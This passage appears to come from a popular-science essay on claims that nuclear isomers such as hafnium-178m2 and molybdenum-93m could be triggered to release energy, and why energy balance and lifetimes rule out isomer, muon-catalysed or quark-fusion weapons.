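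This time Collins objected that the target held too little of the isomer. This objection is weaker than the first, because the formula for *e* does not include the number of nuclei. If X-rays speed up the decay by a factor of 20,000, they do so in small and large samples alike. A small sample only makes the counting less precise, and the published limits already accounted for that. Collins began calling the result his opponents' "second published failure", and sometimes suggested that they had failed on purpose.

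### The claims from Japan

By then Collins had moved his experiments to SPring-8, a synchrotron near Osaka, where he used a narrow, tunable beam. This was a sensible choice if the trigger was a single sharp energy. Early in 2002 his group reported a rise of four standard deviations just above 9.56 keV, the minimum energy an X-ray needs to knock an electron out of hafnium's L shell, one of the atom's inner layers.

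The coincidence gave the group a mechanism that did not depend on the nucleus absorbing X-rays directly. When an X-ray knocks out an inner electron, another electron drops into the hole and the atom has to release the spare energy. It nearly always does so by emitting an X-ray or another electron. Very occasionally, the nucleus absorbs the energy instead, if it has a transition of almost exactly the right energy. Physicists call this nuclear excitation by electronic transition, or NEET. Atoms absorb X-rays far more readily than nuclei do, so NEET, which the critics of 1999 had left open as a possibility, could in principle explain an effect that looked impossible for the nucleus alone.

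The problem was again the size of the claimed effect. The SPring-8 data implied that about one L-shell ionisation in 600 triggered a nucleus. Evgenii Tkalya, a theorist at Moscow State University, calculated that NEET was many orders of magnitude too weak to produce that rate. Michael Harston at Youngstown State reached the same conclusion with a method that had correctly predicted NEET in gold, the one element in which experimenters had definitely seen it. In gold, it happens in about five of every 100 million ionisations. For hafnium-178m2, Harston found an upper limit of one in 100 million, more than 100,000 times below the rate implied by Collins's data.

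Another claim from SPring-8 conflicted with the conservation of energy. A new gamma ray of about 2,457 keV supposedly appeared when X-rays of up to 9.575 keV struck the isomer. A review, *Experimental searches for rare alpha and beta decays* (2019), calculates that only 2,455.67 keV was available, 2,446.09 keV from the isomer and at most 9.575 keV from the X-ray. The reported gamma ray had 1.54 keV more, with an uncertainty of only 0.23 keV, so it can't have come from a nucleus that had absorbed one of the X-rays. The reviewers noticed that ytterbium-174, which the isomer would become by emitting an alpha particle, has a state at about the right energy. They found the match curious but could suggest no mechanism by which that state would emit the gamma ray directly.

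James Carroll, who had co-authored the 1999 paper and since left Collins's group for Youngstown State, led the experiment that was most damaging to Collins. In June 2003 he and his colleagues took a sample to SPring-8 and tested the energy range where Collins had reported the largest effect. They stepped the beam from 9,550 to 9,580 electronvolts and counted for ten minutes at each step, about ten times as long as Collins had. They estimated that their statistical accuracy was at least four and a half times better than in the 2002 paper.

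As a control, they also measured at every energy with the beam on the hafnium and then on the bare beryllium beside it, so that stray X-rays would affect both measurements equally. They saw no sign of triggering. Half-hour runs at 9,567 electronvolts, supposedly the best energy, gave the same counts as runs at 9,000, where Collins expected no effect. Collins had never done the equivalent check with ordinary hafnium and refused to do it, according to Fourmilab's review of a book on the affair.

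H. E. Roberts, who like Carroll had co-written the 1999 paper, led a preliminary survey at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and also found nothing. Collins's supporters could object that the Argonne team had used a broad beam, but the Youngstown and Brookhaven experiments used the narrow, tunable kind that Collins preferred.

The claimed trigger energy had by now moved from about 40 keV to about 10 keV, and the claims now included gamma rays that nobody had seen before, so the Argonne team reanalyzed all its data. The final analysis came out in 2005. *Search for X-Ray Induced Decay of the 31-y Isomer of 178Hf*, a summary of it by Ahmad, Gemmell and colleagues, reports no triggering in any of the claimed ranges, with limits 10,000 to 100,000 times below the claims.

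The positive results all came from Collins's group. Carroll reported that every other group that had published a measurement had found nothing. Still, both sides defended their observations so firmly that, according to the Livermore report on the controversy, an outsider would have difficulty telling a real effect from an over-optimistic reading of the data.

### The Pentagon's programme

In 2002 a senior Pentagon official asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that the department funds, to review the evidence. That September the institute issued a harsher report than JASON's, concluding that the 1999 paper "was flawed and should not have passed peer review" and noting that the Dallas group had broken up after publishing it.

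DARPA went ahead regardless with a programme called Stimulated Isomer Energy Release, and at the end of 2002 it created a panel to consider how to produce the isomer on a large scale. The budget for 2004 and 2005 was $30 million. The Pentagon wrote in a list of militarily critical technologies that hafnium weapons could "revolutionize all aspects of warfare". In *Superbomb*, Weinberger (2006) reports hearsay that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, wanted a hafnium bomb within 18 months.

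The panel was to plan production of the material before anyone had shown that it did anything useful. William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford accelerator physicist on the panel, objected. Before the first meeting, in May 2003, he begged the chairman, Ehsan Khan, to invite someone from the Argonne team as well as Collins. Khan refused, saying it would be too disruptive. Collins then told the panel that the Argonne work had no merit, and nobody from Argonne was there to answer him.

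That August, Herrmannsfeldt and four other panel members wrote to DARPA to ask for a quick independent review of the triggering evidence. Koonin, Zimmerman and several other prominent physicists who were not on the panel supported them. The programme's director, Martin Stickley, replied in January 2004 by sending the dissenters a paper by Collins and urging them to study it. Many nuclear physicists hoped that the Department of Energy would convene its own panel, as it had for cold fusion, but the department said hafnium triggering was a matter for the Pentagon.

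DARPA did pay for some good experiments, including Carroll's work at SPring-8, which produced some of the clearest evidence against triggering. In the spring of 2004 the agency cut the two-year budget roughly in half and said that the 2004 money would now go only to rigorous tests of whether triggering happened at all, which the dissenters had wanted from the start.

The programme continued despite the reviews until publicity ended it. Zimmerman had talked to Sharon Weinberger, a defence journalist, and her article on the hafnium bomb appeared on the cover of the Washington Post's Sunday magazine in March 2004. According to AIP, both Armed Services Committees in Congress then recommended against funding the programme for 2005, for which the administration had requested $4.0 million. Zimmerman writes that within months the law barred the Pentagon from spending money on isomers.

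Some work continued with money from the Department of Energy, including an experiment at Brookhaven called TRIP (Triggered Isomer Proof) that was meant to settle the question. Its organisers asked the critics to comment on the plan, on the understanding that the critics would accept a positive result if the experiment followed their suggestions. Zimmerman proposed comparing the isomer with ordinary hafnium without telling the experimenters which was in the beam, so that they could not tune their instruments to favour a signal. The organisers rejected all of his suggestions. Pat McDaniel, who led the experiment, was apparently the P. McDaniel who had signed Collins's 1999 paper, in which case the experiment was hardly independent.

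Khan later wrote that TRIP had been so successful that an evaluation board recommended more research. In 2007 Zimmerman could find no published results, and joked that the government had classified them as "Top Secret/Embarrassing". Supporters of triggering say that a report with restricted circulation confirmed the effect in 2008. Outsiders can't read that report, and the experiment lacked the controls its critics had asked for, so its result doesn't outweigh the published ones. Livermore reviewed the whole subject that year, consulting both Collins and his critics, and still found it very unlikely that anyone could use the isomer to store energy.

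The government had good reason to pay for careful tests of a possible new explosive. The State Department put isomer weapons on its export-control list, while accepting that they were impossible at the time, because less than seven years had passed between the discovery of fission and Hiroshima. Livermore's own experiments began partly from the same worry. *Testing the Physics of Nuclear Isomers* (Hazi, 2005) explains that the Department of Energy paid for them because triggering, if real, would have raised new national security questions. The Pentagon's mistake was to disregard the careful tests and continue its work on hafnium.

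### Why it would not explode

Suppose that Collins had been right about everything he measured. A hafnium bomb would still not have worked, although not for want of energy.

Collins understated the energy when he told the production panel that a golf ball filled with the isomer would hold as much as 10 tons of explosive. A golf ball has a volume of about 41 cubic centimetres, and hafnium weighs 13.3 grams per cubic centimetre, so the ball would weigh about 540 grams. Each gram of the pure isomer stores 1.3 gigajoules, as much as 317 kilograms of TNT. The ball would therefore hold as much energy as about 170 tonnes of TNT, 17 times his figure. He may have had a diluted material in mind.

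The two-kiloton yield given for the hand grenade in Zimmerman's briefing was, by contrast, too high. Even if the grenade were five pounds of pure isomer and released all its energy, it would yield the equivalent of only about 720 tonnes of TNT. Later versions of the proposal reduced the figure to two tons. Zimmerman still wondered how a soldier could hold something so radioactive, or throw it far enough to survive.

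The scheme fails because triggering the isomer takes more energy than it releases. Herrmannsfeldt estimated that it would take 16 million electronvolts of X-rays to release 2.45 million, and the estimate follows almost entirely from Collins's own numbers. Each L-shell ionisation takes an X-ray of at least 9.56 keV. If one ionisation in 600 triggers a nucleus, each triggered nucleus requires 600 × 9.56 keV, or about 5.7 million electronvolts. Herrmannsfeldt assumed that only half the hafnium was in the isomeric state, which doubles the requirement to 11.5 million. The rest of the 16 million presumably allows for X-rays that knock out other electrons instead. Even with pure isomer, the 5.7 million electronvolts required would be more than twice the energy released.

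In its first paper, Collins's group described an energy gain of about 60, because an X-ray photon of about 40 keV released 2,446 keV. That ratio leaves out the energy of all the X-ray photons that triggered no release.

The same arithmetic rules out a chain reaction, which would need a *k* of at least 1, where *k* is now the average number of further decays that each decay triggers. Even if all 2.45 million electronvolts from one nucleus became X-rays of exactly 9.56 keV, there would be only 256 of them. At one success in 600, they would trigger 0.43 further decays on average. So *k* is at most 0.43, and the reaction dies out within a few steps. No arrangement of the material can raise this limit, because it comes from the energy available.

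The gamma rays that the isomer actually emits would do far worse. They have energies of up to several hundred keV, which they lose by scattering off electrons and knocking them out of atoms. This mostly heats the metal, and few of the gamma rays would produce the right kind of ionisation. Triggering would be even less likely if the X-rays had to excite the nucleus directly, as Collins first proposed, because a nucleus absorbs a photon only if the photon's energy almost exactly matches one of its transitions. Hartouni (2008), in *An Assessment of Nuclear Isomers as an Energy Storage Medium*, points out that each decay produces about ten gamma rays, so each gamma ray would need roughly a one-in-ten chance of triggering another nucleus to sustain a chain reaction. Without an energy match, the chance is practically zero. One supporter suggested mixing in another element to convert the gamma rays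 to the right energy, but could not say which element.

Hartouni also calculated the average energy returned per 10 keV X-ray, first using the absorption Collins claimed and then using the highest value consistent with the Argonne experiments.

| | With Collins's absorption | At the Argonne limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy released per X-ray | about 1 keV | about 0.01 electronvolts |
| Released energy ÷ energy of the X-ray | 0.1 | one millionth |
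| Released energy ÷ energy used to make the X-ray | one hundred-thousandth | one ten-billionth |

The figure of 0.1 is close to Herrmannsfeldt's, which works out at 0.15, although the two assume different mechanisms. The last row is much worse because an X-ray tube wastes most of its electricity. Hartouni found that neutrons would not help either. A neutron that makes the isomer decay comes out with extra energy, but the number of neutrons does not grow. Adding a second material to supply more neutrons reduced their number.

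Timing would prevent a powerful explosion even if *k* could exceed 1. According to Zimmerman, JASON argued that the isomer's natural decay constantly fills the material with gamma rays. A gram undergoes about 2.4 trillion decays a second, so any material capable of a chain reaction would start one during assembly and blow itself apart with almost no yield. The four-second state is another obstacle, because a nucleus that passes through it has released only about 1.3 of its 2.45 million electronvolts beforehand. The rest comes out over several seconds, too slowly to add to an explosion. Collins later claimed that triggering bypassed this state, but never explained convincingly how.

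Measurements therefore rule out hafnium-178m2 as an explosive. They exclude triggering as strong as Collins reported, at the X-ray energies he reported, but not every possible way of triggering the isomer. Walker, in *Nuclear structure of 178Hf related to the spin-16, 31-year isomer*, considers the reports of low-energy triggering refuted but leaves open what photon energy would work. Physicists expect any such effect to be as weak as in other nuclei, and later experiments have looked for other ways to trigger isomers. A bomb would need a stronger effect than Collins claimed, and the Argonne team could not detect even a ten-thousandth of what he claimed. Hartouni attributes the failure to the physics of the isomer rather than to engineering, and argues that all nuclear isomers share the properties responsible.

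## Nuclear isomers since hafnium

After hafnium, interest in isomers moved to triggering them with electrons. In nuclear excitation by electron capture, or NEEC, a free electron drops into an empty place in an atom. The atom would normally emit the released energy as an X-ray, but in NEEC the energy goes into the nucleus instead. The process resembles NEET, the mechanism suggested for hafnium, except that the electron starts outside the atom.

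Goldanskii and Namiot proposed NEEC in 1976. It is the reverse of internal conversion, a common kind of decay in which an excited nucleus ejects one of the atom's electrons instead of emitting a gamma ray. Internal conversion certainly happens, so physicists have little doubt that NEEC does too, but they dispute how often. The electron's kinetic energy, plus the energy it releases by binding to the atom, has to match the gap between the nucleus's two energy levels. The tolerance is at best about one electronvolt out of several thousand, and for some captures it is a ten-millionth of an electronvolt.

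### The 2018 experiment

The test case was molybdenum-93m, an isomer that stores 2,420 kiloelectronvolts (keV) and has a half-life of 6.85 hours. Maheshwari, Van Isacker and Walker (2025) explain in *Origin of the electric hexadecapole isomer in 93Mo* why it lasts so long. The state it would normally decay to lies just above it in energy, so the nucleus has to shed four units of spin in a single step, which is slow. That higher state is also a convenient trigger level, because it is only 4.85 keV away and a nucleus that reaches it starts to decay within a few billionths of a second. In principle, adding less than 5 keV therefore releases more than 2,400 keV.

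*Isomer depletion as experimental evidence of nuclear excitation by electron capture* (Chiara, Carroll and colleagues, 2018) reported the first observation of NEEC. James Carroll had worked on both sides of the hafnium dispute. The team made the isomers in an accelerator and let them fly into a layer of carbon backed with lead, which stripped off many of their electrons. Relative to a fast-moving ion (an atom that has lost electrons), the electrons in the carbon each have a few keV of energy. That energy falls as the ion slows down, so each ion passes through a range of energies that may include one that allows NEEC.

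A nucleus that has jumped to the trigger level emits a gamma ray of 268 keV, while an isomer that decays naturally emits one of 263 keV. From the 268-keV gamma rays, the team calculated that the probability of a jump was 0.010 ± 0.003 per ion, or about one in 100. It attributed the jumps to NEEC by elimination. It estimated that ordinary collisions between nuclei would cause a jump in about one ion in a million, and it knew of no other process that could produce jumps at close to the measured rate. But it had not calculated how often NEEC should happen under those conditions.

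The result attracted some military interest. Argonne National Laboratory, which had several physicists on the team, said scientists at the Army Research Laboratory hoped for power sources with 100,000 times the energy of chemical batteries of the same weight.

### Two objections

Wu, Keitel and Pálffy (2019), in *93mMo isomer depletion via beam-based nuclear excitation by electron capture*, did the missing calculation by adding up 648 ways in which the ion could capture an electron. The total probability was about 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹, some 400 million times below the reported value. Capture is strongest into the atom's inner shells, but this requires an ion that has lost nearly all its electrons, and hardly any ions have lost that many at the speeds where the energies would match. Using other models of how the ions slow down and lose electrons changed the total by no more than 17 per cent, and the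 calculation's assumptions favoured a higher NEEC probability.

This did not show that the 2018 measurement was wrong, because the gamma rays show only that a nucleus jumped, not what made it jump. Wu and his colleagues left open the possibility that some unknown process was responsible. Other theorists later calculated that some of the capture routes were stronger, but a gap of many orders of magnitude remained between theory and measurement. Maheshwari and colleagues have since widened it slightly by calculating that the nuclear step is about 40 per cent weaker than earlier work assumed.

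The other objection was to the measurement. Freshly made molybdenum-93 nuclei can also emit 268-keV gamma rays as they lose energy, without becoming isomers. Chiara's team had therefore counted a 268-keV gamma ray only if it arrived together with others known to come from nuclei on their way into the isomer. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Overestimated isomer depletion due to contamination*, argued that this filter still let some unrelated gamma rays through. They estimated that these would coincide by chance for between 0.03 and 0.5 per cent of isomers, compared with a claimed effect of 1 per cent.

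They also found a peak at 263 keV in data that should not have contained one, since the isomer usually emits that gamma ray hours later. The peak was about twice as strong as the one at 268 keV, about the same ratio as in less strictly filtered data. Chance coincidences alone would explain at most half the claimed effect, so the critics' explanation also requires other contamination. Chiara's team published a reply. But the stray peak is hard to explain if the filter worked, and Guo's group seems to have been right to treat 0.010 as an upper limit.

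### Moving the isomers away from the noise

Guo's group suggested settling the matter by carrying the isomers several metres from where the accelerator makes them, to leave the other gamma rays behind. The group then did this at Lanzhou in China, in what the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes as the first use of an isomer beam to study NEEC. In the 2022 experiment, the group found no significant signal and put the probability below 2 × 10⁻⁵, at least 500 times lower than the 2018 figure.

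That beam delivered only about 400 isomers a second, which made up just 0.6 per cent of its particles. Its ions also had an energy of only about 460 million electronvolts, while those in the 2018 experiment probably had between 300 and 600 million in the carbon, so a defender of the original claim could say the new test had missed some of the right speeds. *A cryogenic gas target for high-intensity radioactive ion beam production at HIRFL-RIBLL* (2026) describes the improved beam, with about 5,400 isomers a second, a purity of nearly 20 per cent and more than twice the energy per ion. The faster ions passed through the whole disputed range as they slowed down.

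With this beam the group finally saw the isomers release their energy. Ding, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Isomer depletion of Mo 93m triggered by inelastic nuclear scattering*, measured the probability of release as 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ in lead, with an uncertainty of about 10 per cent, and 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ in carbon, with an uncertainty of about 28 per cent. The probability claimed in 2018 was 500 times the lead figure and about 2,100 times the carbon figure. The carbon figure is the fairer comparison, because Chiara's team thought the captures had happened in the carbon. Both results agree with calculations for inelastic nuclear scattering, in which the isomer hits another nucleus and the impact raises it to the trigger level. The 2018 team had considered such ordinary collisions and judged them too rare to explain its signal.

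The 2020 critics and the 2022 and 2026 experimenters are largely the same people, and Wu is a co-author of the latest paper, so a repeat by another laboratory would be welcome. Still, the measurement, the theory and the 2018 team's own rough estimate for collisions now more or less agree. *Advances in laser-assisted nuclear decay and nuclear excitation*, a May 2026 review by Xiao, Cheng and colleagues, treats the 2018 result as historically important but substantially reinterpreted.

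Colliding the isomers with other nuclei uses far more energy than it releases. Each ion in the 2026 beam carried about 1,080 million electronvolts of kinetic energy. At a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, it released an average of 48 electronvolts of stored energy, about 22 million times less. Even with the probability claimed in 2018, the beam would have used thousands of times more energy than it released.

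Physicists may still observe NEEC. Zhou Xiaohong, one of the Lanzhou physicists, calls it a promising way to release an isomer's energy, but thinks that seeing it may take a plasma or colliding beams of ions and electrons, according to the Institute of Modern Physics' *Physicists Clarify Key Mechanism Behind Energy Release in Molybdenum-93* (2026). The expected effects are tiny. *Probing Nuclear Excitation by Electron Capture in an Electron Beam Ion Trap* (Tu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes holding tens of thousands of ions in an electron beam for ten hours, which would excite about 18 nuclei. For molybdenum-93m in a laser-made plasma, Wu and colleagues cite a NEEC probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, which would release an average of 0.00024 electronvolts per nucleus, about a hundredth of the heat energy an atom has at room temperature.

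### Thorium-229

While the molybdenum claim was being discredited, other physicists learned to control a nucleus with light. Thorium-229 has an excited state only 8.4 electronvolts above its lowest one, the smallest such gap known in any nucleus. In *A thorium-229 optical nuclear clock with feedback loop*, Toscani De Col, Riebner and colleagues (2026) explain that the gap is so small because the electrical and nuclear contributions to it, each measured in millions of electronvolts, happen to almost cancel.

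Physicists suspected in 1976 that the thorium-229 isomer had an energy below 100 electronvolts, confirmed its existence in 2016, and excited it with a laser in 2024. Elwell, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Laser excitation of the 229Th nuclear isomeric transition in a solid-state host*, shone ultraviolet light on crystals containing thorium-229 and saw a faint glow that faded over about ten minutes. The glow appeared only when the laser light had a wavelength of 148.382 nanometres, the same wavelength another team had just found using a different kind of crystal. A control crystal containing ordinary thorium-232 did not glow this way.

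By June 2026 Toscani De Col and colleagues had built a working clock in Vienna that keeps its laser tuned to the thorium nuclei. They are also using it to look for dark matter, because the near-cancellation makes the energy step very sensitive to small changes in the forces of nature.

None of this is useful for a weapon, because 8.4 electronvolts per nucleus is only about as much energy as a chemical reaction releases. A gram of pure thorium-229 with every nucleus excited would hold about 3.5 kilojoules, slightly less than a gram of TNT, and in a crystal it would lose most of that within about 15 minutes. The laser also has to supply all the energy that later comes out, whereas a weapon would need a small input of energy to trigger a much larger release.

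### Tantalum-180

Triggering is best established in tantalum-180m, which has the opposite problem of being extraordinarily stable. It is stable because it has nine units of spin, while the two states below it have only one and two. It is the only isomer found in nature and makes up 0.012 per cent of ordinary tantalum, a metal used in electronics. In *Deep-underground search for the decay of 180m-Ta with an ultra-low-background HPGe detector* (2023), Cerroni, Dell'Oro and colleagues monitored two kilograms of tantalum for 528 days and saw no decays. They put the half-life for releasing the stored energy directly above 4 × 10¹⁵ years, about 300,000 times the age of the universe. *Probing Internal Conversion and Dark-Matter-Induced De-excitation of 180mTa* (December 2025) still listed only lower limits.

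*Direct determination of the excitation energy of quasi-stable isomer 180mTa* (2022) measured how much heavier tantalum-180m is than the same nucleus in its lowest state. The difference is slightly less than half a part per million, which by *E = mc²* means the isomer stores 76.8 keV. Gram for gram, that is about 10,000 times the energy of TNT. A kilogram of ordinary tantalum, only a tiny fraction of which is the isomer, contains slightly more isomer energy than a kilogram of TNT contains chemical energy.

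The tantalum-180 isomer is safe because releasing its energy takes a much more energetic photon. Alexa reports in *Mediating states in 180Ta* that experimenters emptied the isomer with photons of about 1.01 million electronvolts and upwards, well below the 2.8 million of the early experiments but still 13 times the stored energy. The nucleus then emits the photon's energy again along with the stored 76,800 electronvolts. The total is about 1.09 million electronvolts, enough for at most one new photon of the required energy. So *k* could never exceed 1, even if no energy were lost, and the reaction could not grow. In practice, as with hafnium, nearly all the photons would lose too much energy to electrons before they could trigger another nucleus.

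### Could a better isomer be waiting?

| Isomer | Energy per nucleus (electronvolts) | Energy per gram, compared with TNT | How long it lasts | Demonstrated trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorium-229m | 8.4 | 0.8 times | about 10 minutes in a crystal | none (the laser charges it) |
| Tantalum-180m | 76,800 | 10,000 times | no decay ever seen | photons of at least 1.01 million electronvolts |
| Molybdenum-93m | 2.42 million | 600,000 times | half-life of 6.85 hours | collisions, which work about twice in 100,000 tries |
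| Hafnium-178m2 | 2.45 million | 300,000 times | half-life of 31 years | none |

Physicists have catalogued more than two thousand isomers, so there could be a better candidate than these four. It would have to pass the same four tests as any other substitute for uranium and plutonium.

The requirement for stored energy is easy to meet, because 1 or 2 million electronvolts per nucleus is plenty. An isomer is unlikely to store nearly as much energy as fission releases, since a nucleus with much more than about 8 million electronvolts of excess energy can usually emit a neutron.

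The trigger is much harder, because a low-energy trigger tends to be weak. In the type of transition that molybdenum-93m needs, the rate at which a nucleus emits light is proportional to the fifth power of the energy, so halving the energy makes emission 32 times slower. Absorption becomes weaker too. NEEC was attractive because nuclei exchange small amounts of energy with electrons more readily than with light, but its calculated effect is still minute. Hartouni's objection to a chain reaction in hafnium, that the gamma rays have the wrong energies, applies to other isomers too.

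An isomer that decays quickly would set off any chain reaction too early, as hafnium would, and could not be stockpiled. A gram of pure molybdenum-93m would give off about 70 kilowatts, mostly as gamma rays, and nine-tenths of it would decay within a day. A much longer half-life would solve these problems, but the longest-lived isomers tend to hold less energy, since a nucleus with more energy usually has more ways to lose it. *Nuclear Isomers at the Extremes of their Properties* (2024) describes three isomers with half-lives of 200,000 years or more. The most energetic of them stores 271 keV, a ninth as much as hafnium-178m2.

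Someone would also have to make the isomer and supply the energy it stores, as with antimatter, because no isomer except tantalum-180m occurs naturally in useful amounts. At 5,400 nuclei a second, the Lanzhou beam could never build up more than about 190 million molybdenum isomers, because they would then be decaying as fast as they arrived. Together they would hold less than a ten-thousandth of a joule. The beam's designers wanted purity rather than bulk, so its output is a poor guide to the most a factory could make, but a gram would require more than ten trillion times as many isomers.

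Measurements rule out all four isomers in the table as explosives, for reasons general enough that any other known isomer is very unlikely to work. The measurements cannot rule out a nucleus that nobody has studied. But most undiscovered isomers are probably in exotic nuclei that decay quickly and that laboratories make a few at a time, so there would be too little material for a weapon even if one of them had a good trigger.

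## Particle-physics discoveries that briefly looked like new energy sources

Physicists have several times found an unexpected reaction and had to work out whether it mattered. In 1956 a group at Berkeley briefly thought it had solved the world's energy problem. In 2017 a calculation about quarks frightened the theorist who had made it. In 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb asked whether it might ignite the air. Physicists answered these questions by comparing the energy a reaction releases with the energy needed to start or sustain it, and by considering how long the particles involved last.

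### Muons and cold hydrogen

The muon is a short-lived relative of the electron, with the same negative charge and about 207 times the mass. Luis Alvarez's group discovered by accident that muons can make hydrogen fuse. The group was photographing other particles in a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. Alvarez (1969) recalls in *Recent Developments in Particle Physics* that the beam was poor by later standards and let in many unwanted muons. Some of their tracks stopped, and a second track began about a millimetre away. The second track was always about the same length, so the particle that made it always started with about 5.4 million electronvolts of energy.

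Alvarez at first suggested a new particle. Then Jack Crawford, an astrophysicist, remembered that 5.4 million electronvolts is the energy released when a proton fuses with a deuteron, the nucleus of deuterium. *The Discovery of Muon Catalysis of Nuclear Fusion* (Stevenson, 1993) describes how Edward Teller talked through the atomic physics with the group the next morning in about an hour.

A muon is heavier than an electron and orbits closer to the nucleus, so an atom shrinks about 200 times when a muon replaces its electron. The shrunken atom is electrically neutral and drifts through the liquid without leaving bubbles, which explained the gap. If the atom meets a deuteron, the muon moves to the deuteron, which binds it slightly more tightly. The new atom then joins with a proton. The muon holds the two nuclei about 200 times closer together than electrons would, and at that distance they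 can fuse without heating. The fusion ejects the muon, which can then repeat the process.

The group's first hasty calculations suggested that one muon would cause enough fusions to release more energy than making more muons required. For a short time, Alvarez writes, they thought they had solved mankind's fuel problems "for the rest of time". Better estimates showed that the first calculations were wrong by several orders of magnitude. Time's *New Nuclear Energy* reports that by the time Alvarez announced the discovery that December, he was comparing nuclear physicists to a boy who finds a penny and thinks he will be a millionaire. Charles Frank had already proposed the reaction in 1947 and Yakov Zeldovich had developed the idea, but nobody at Berkeley knew their papers.

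### Why muons cost too much

Deuterium and tritium work much better than the mixture in Alvarez's chamber. They release 17.6 million electronvolts per fusion, and a muon can fuse many pairs before it is lost. It can be lost in two ways. It lives for only about 2.2 millionths of a second, and it sometimes sticks to the helium nucleus that the fusion has just made. The average number of fusions per muon is therefore

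1 / (chance of decaying per cycle + chance of sticking per cycle).

*Comprehensive study of muon-catalyzed nuclear reaction processes in the dtμ molecule* (2021) gives typical values that imply losses per fusion of about 0.33 per cent from decay and 0.5 per cent from sticking, or about 120 fusions per muon. The highest number observed is 150 ± 20, according to *The MuFusE Large-Volume Diamond Anvil Cell for Exploring Muon-Catalyzed Fusion* (2026).

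A muon that causes 150 fusions returns about 2,600 million electronvolts, but making it in an accelerator takes about 5,000 million. *Muon-Catalyzed Nuclear Fusion* (2026) puts the return at 0.53 of the energy spent and break-even at about 284 fusions. Faster fusion alone would not be enough, because a sticking chance of 0.5 per cent would limit a muon to 200 fusions on average even if each cycle took no time. Break-even would also require less sticking or a way to make muons with less energy. The proton–deuteron reaction of 1956 was much further from break-even. It releases 5.4 million electronvolts per fusion, so each muon would have to cause more than 900 fusions. Even after adding deuterium, Alvarez's group saw only two examples of a muon causing a second fusion.

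A shortfall of a factor of two is small by the standards of this subject, and physicists still work on muon catalysis as a possible source of power. It would not work as a weapon, even if muons took less energy to make, because it would need too many of them at once. A muon's mass alone is equivalent to 105.7 million electronvolts, six times the energy released when deuterium and tritium fuse, so the fusion cannot create another muon. Every muon therefore has to come from an accelerator, whereas fission in a uranium bomb produces the neutrons that sustain it. Matching one kilogram of TNT would take about 10¹⁶ muons within a few millionths of a second, and nobody can stockpile them beforehand.

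### Fusing quarks

Protons and neutrons each contain three quarks of the two lightest kinds. Colliders can also make short-lived particles that contain heavier quarks, such as strange, charm and bottom quarks. In July 2017 the LHCb experiment at CERN announced a particle with two charm quarks and measured its mass. Karliner and Rosner (2017), in *Quark-level analogue of nuclear fusion with doubly-heavy baryons*, inferred from this mass that two particles with one charm quark each could rearrange into the new particle and a neutron, which together would weigh less than the original two. As in ordinary fusion, the missing mass would be released as energy.

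The calculation is a subtraction. All the figures below are in millions of electronvolts, the unit in which particle physicists also give masses.

| Heavy quark | Mass of the two original particles | Mass of the products | Energy released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange | 2,231.4 | 2,254.5 | −23.1 (absorbs energy) |
| Charm | 4,573.0 | 4,561.0 | 12.0 |
| Bottom | 11,239.2 | about 11,101 | about 138 |

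The figure for bottom quarks was a prediction, with an uncertainty of 12 million electronvolts, because nobody had yet measured the mass of a particle containing two bottom quarks. The same method had predicted the mass of the double-charm particle to within 6 million electronvolts, which is a good reason to trust it. Karliner and Rosner gave the same energies in *Mass inequalities for baryons with heavy quarks* (2019).

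The bottom-quark result made the news because the reaction releases 138 million electronvolts, about eight times as much as the fusion of deuterium and tritium. "It was a shocker," Marek Karliner said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Fusion breakthrough explained*. But bottom quarks are heavy, so the reaction releases only about three times as much energy per unit of mass as ordinary fusion.

The fusion reaction is harmless mainly because the particles it needs, which contain a bottom quark, last only about a trillionth of a second. Karliner and Rosner calculate that one kind, even at high energy, would travel about a millimetre before decaying. They call such particles "stable" only because they last much longer than the fusion reaction, which takes about 10⁻²³ seconds. Releasing as much energy as a kilogram of TNT would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ of these particles, all existing during the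 same trillionth of a second and close enough together to react.

The energy balance is just as bad. An accelerator has to supply at least 11,239 million electronvolts, the energy equivalent of the two original particles' mass, and their fusion releases only 138 million, little more than 1 per cent of that. The reaction also could not multiply, because 138 million electronvolts is far too little to make another bottom quark.

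### Karliner's decision to publish

Karliner told the news site Live Science that he was "scared" when he first realised such a reaction was possible, according to *The Subatomic Discovery That Physicists Considered Keeping Secret*, which Scientific American reprinted from the site. He and Jonathan Rosner worked out that it could not become a chain reaction. Before publishing, they showed the idea privately to colleagues, who agreed. Karliner said he would not have published if he had thought for a moment that it had any military use.

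This order was sensible, but the case was easy. The lifetime of the bottom quark was already well known, so the reassurance took little work and was hard to dispute. We can't tell from this story what the two would have done if the answer had been unclear. Keeping quiet might not have achieved much anyway, because LHCb had already published the crucial mass and any other physicist with a table of particle masses could have done the same subtraction. The colleagues they consulted would also have had to keep the secret.

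### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere also came from Teller. He raised it at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If the bomb made the air hot enough, fusion might heat the surrounding air and spread without limit. Robert Oppenheimer visited Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, and they agreed that the question needed more experiments. Hans Bethe estimated that the probability was very low.

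The surviving calculation is from 1946, a year after the first test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as X-rays. At such temperatures, electrons break loose from their atoms and emit X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. A fusion burn can spread only if it produces energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

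Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three used a deliberately high guess. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched with enough energy would fuse, and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the most any likely version of the reaction could supply. Even so, in their calculations the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 blog post that goes through the report step by step, puts its lowest value at 1.6. At lower temperatures it was in the thousands.

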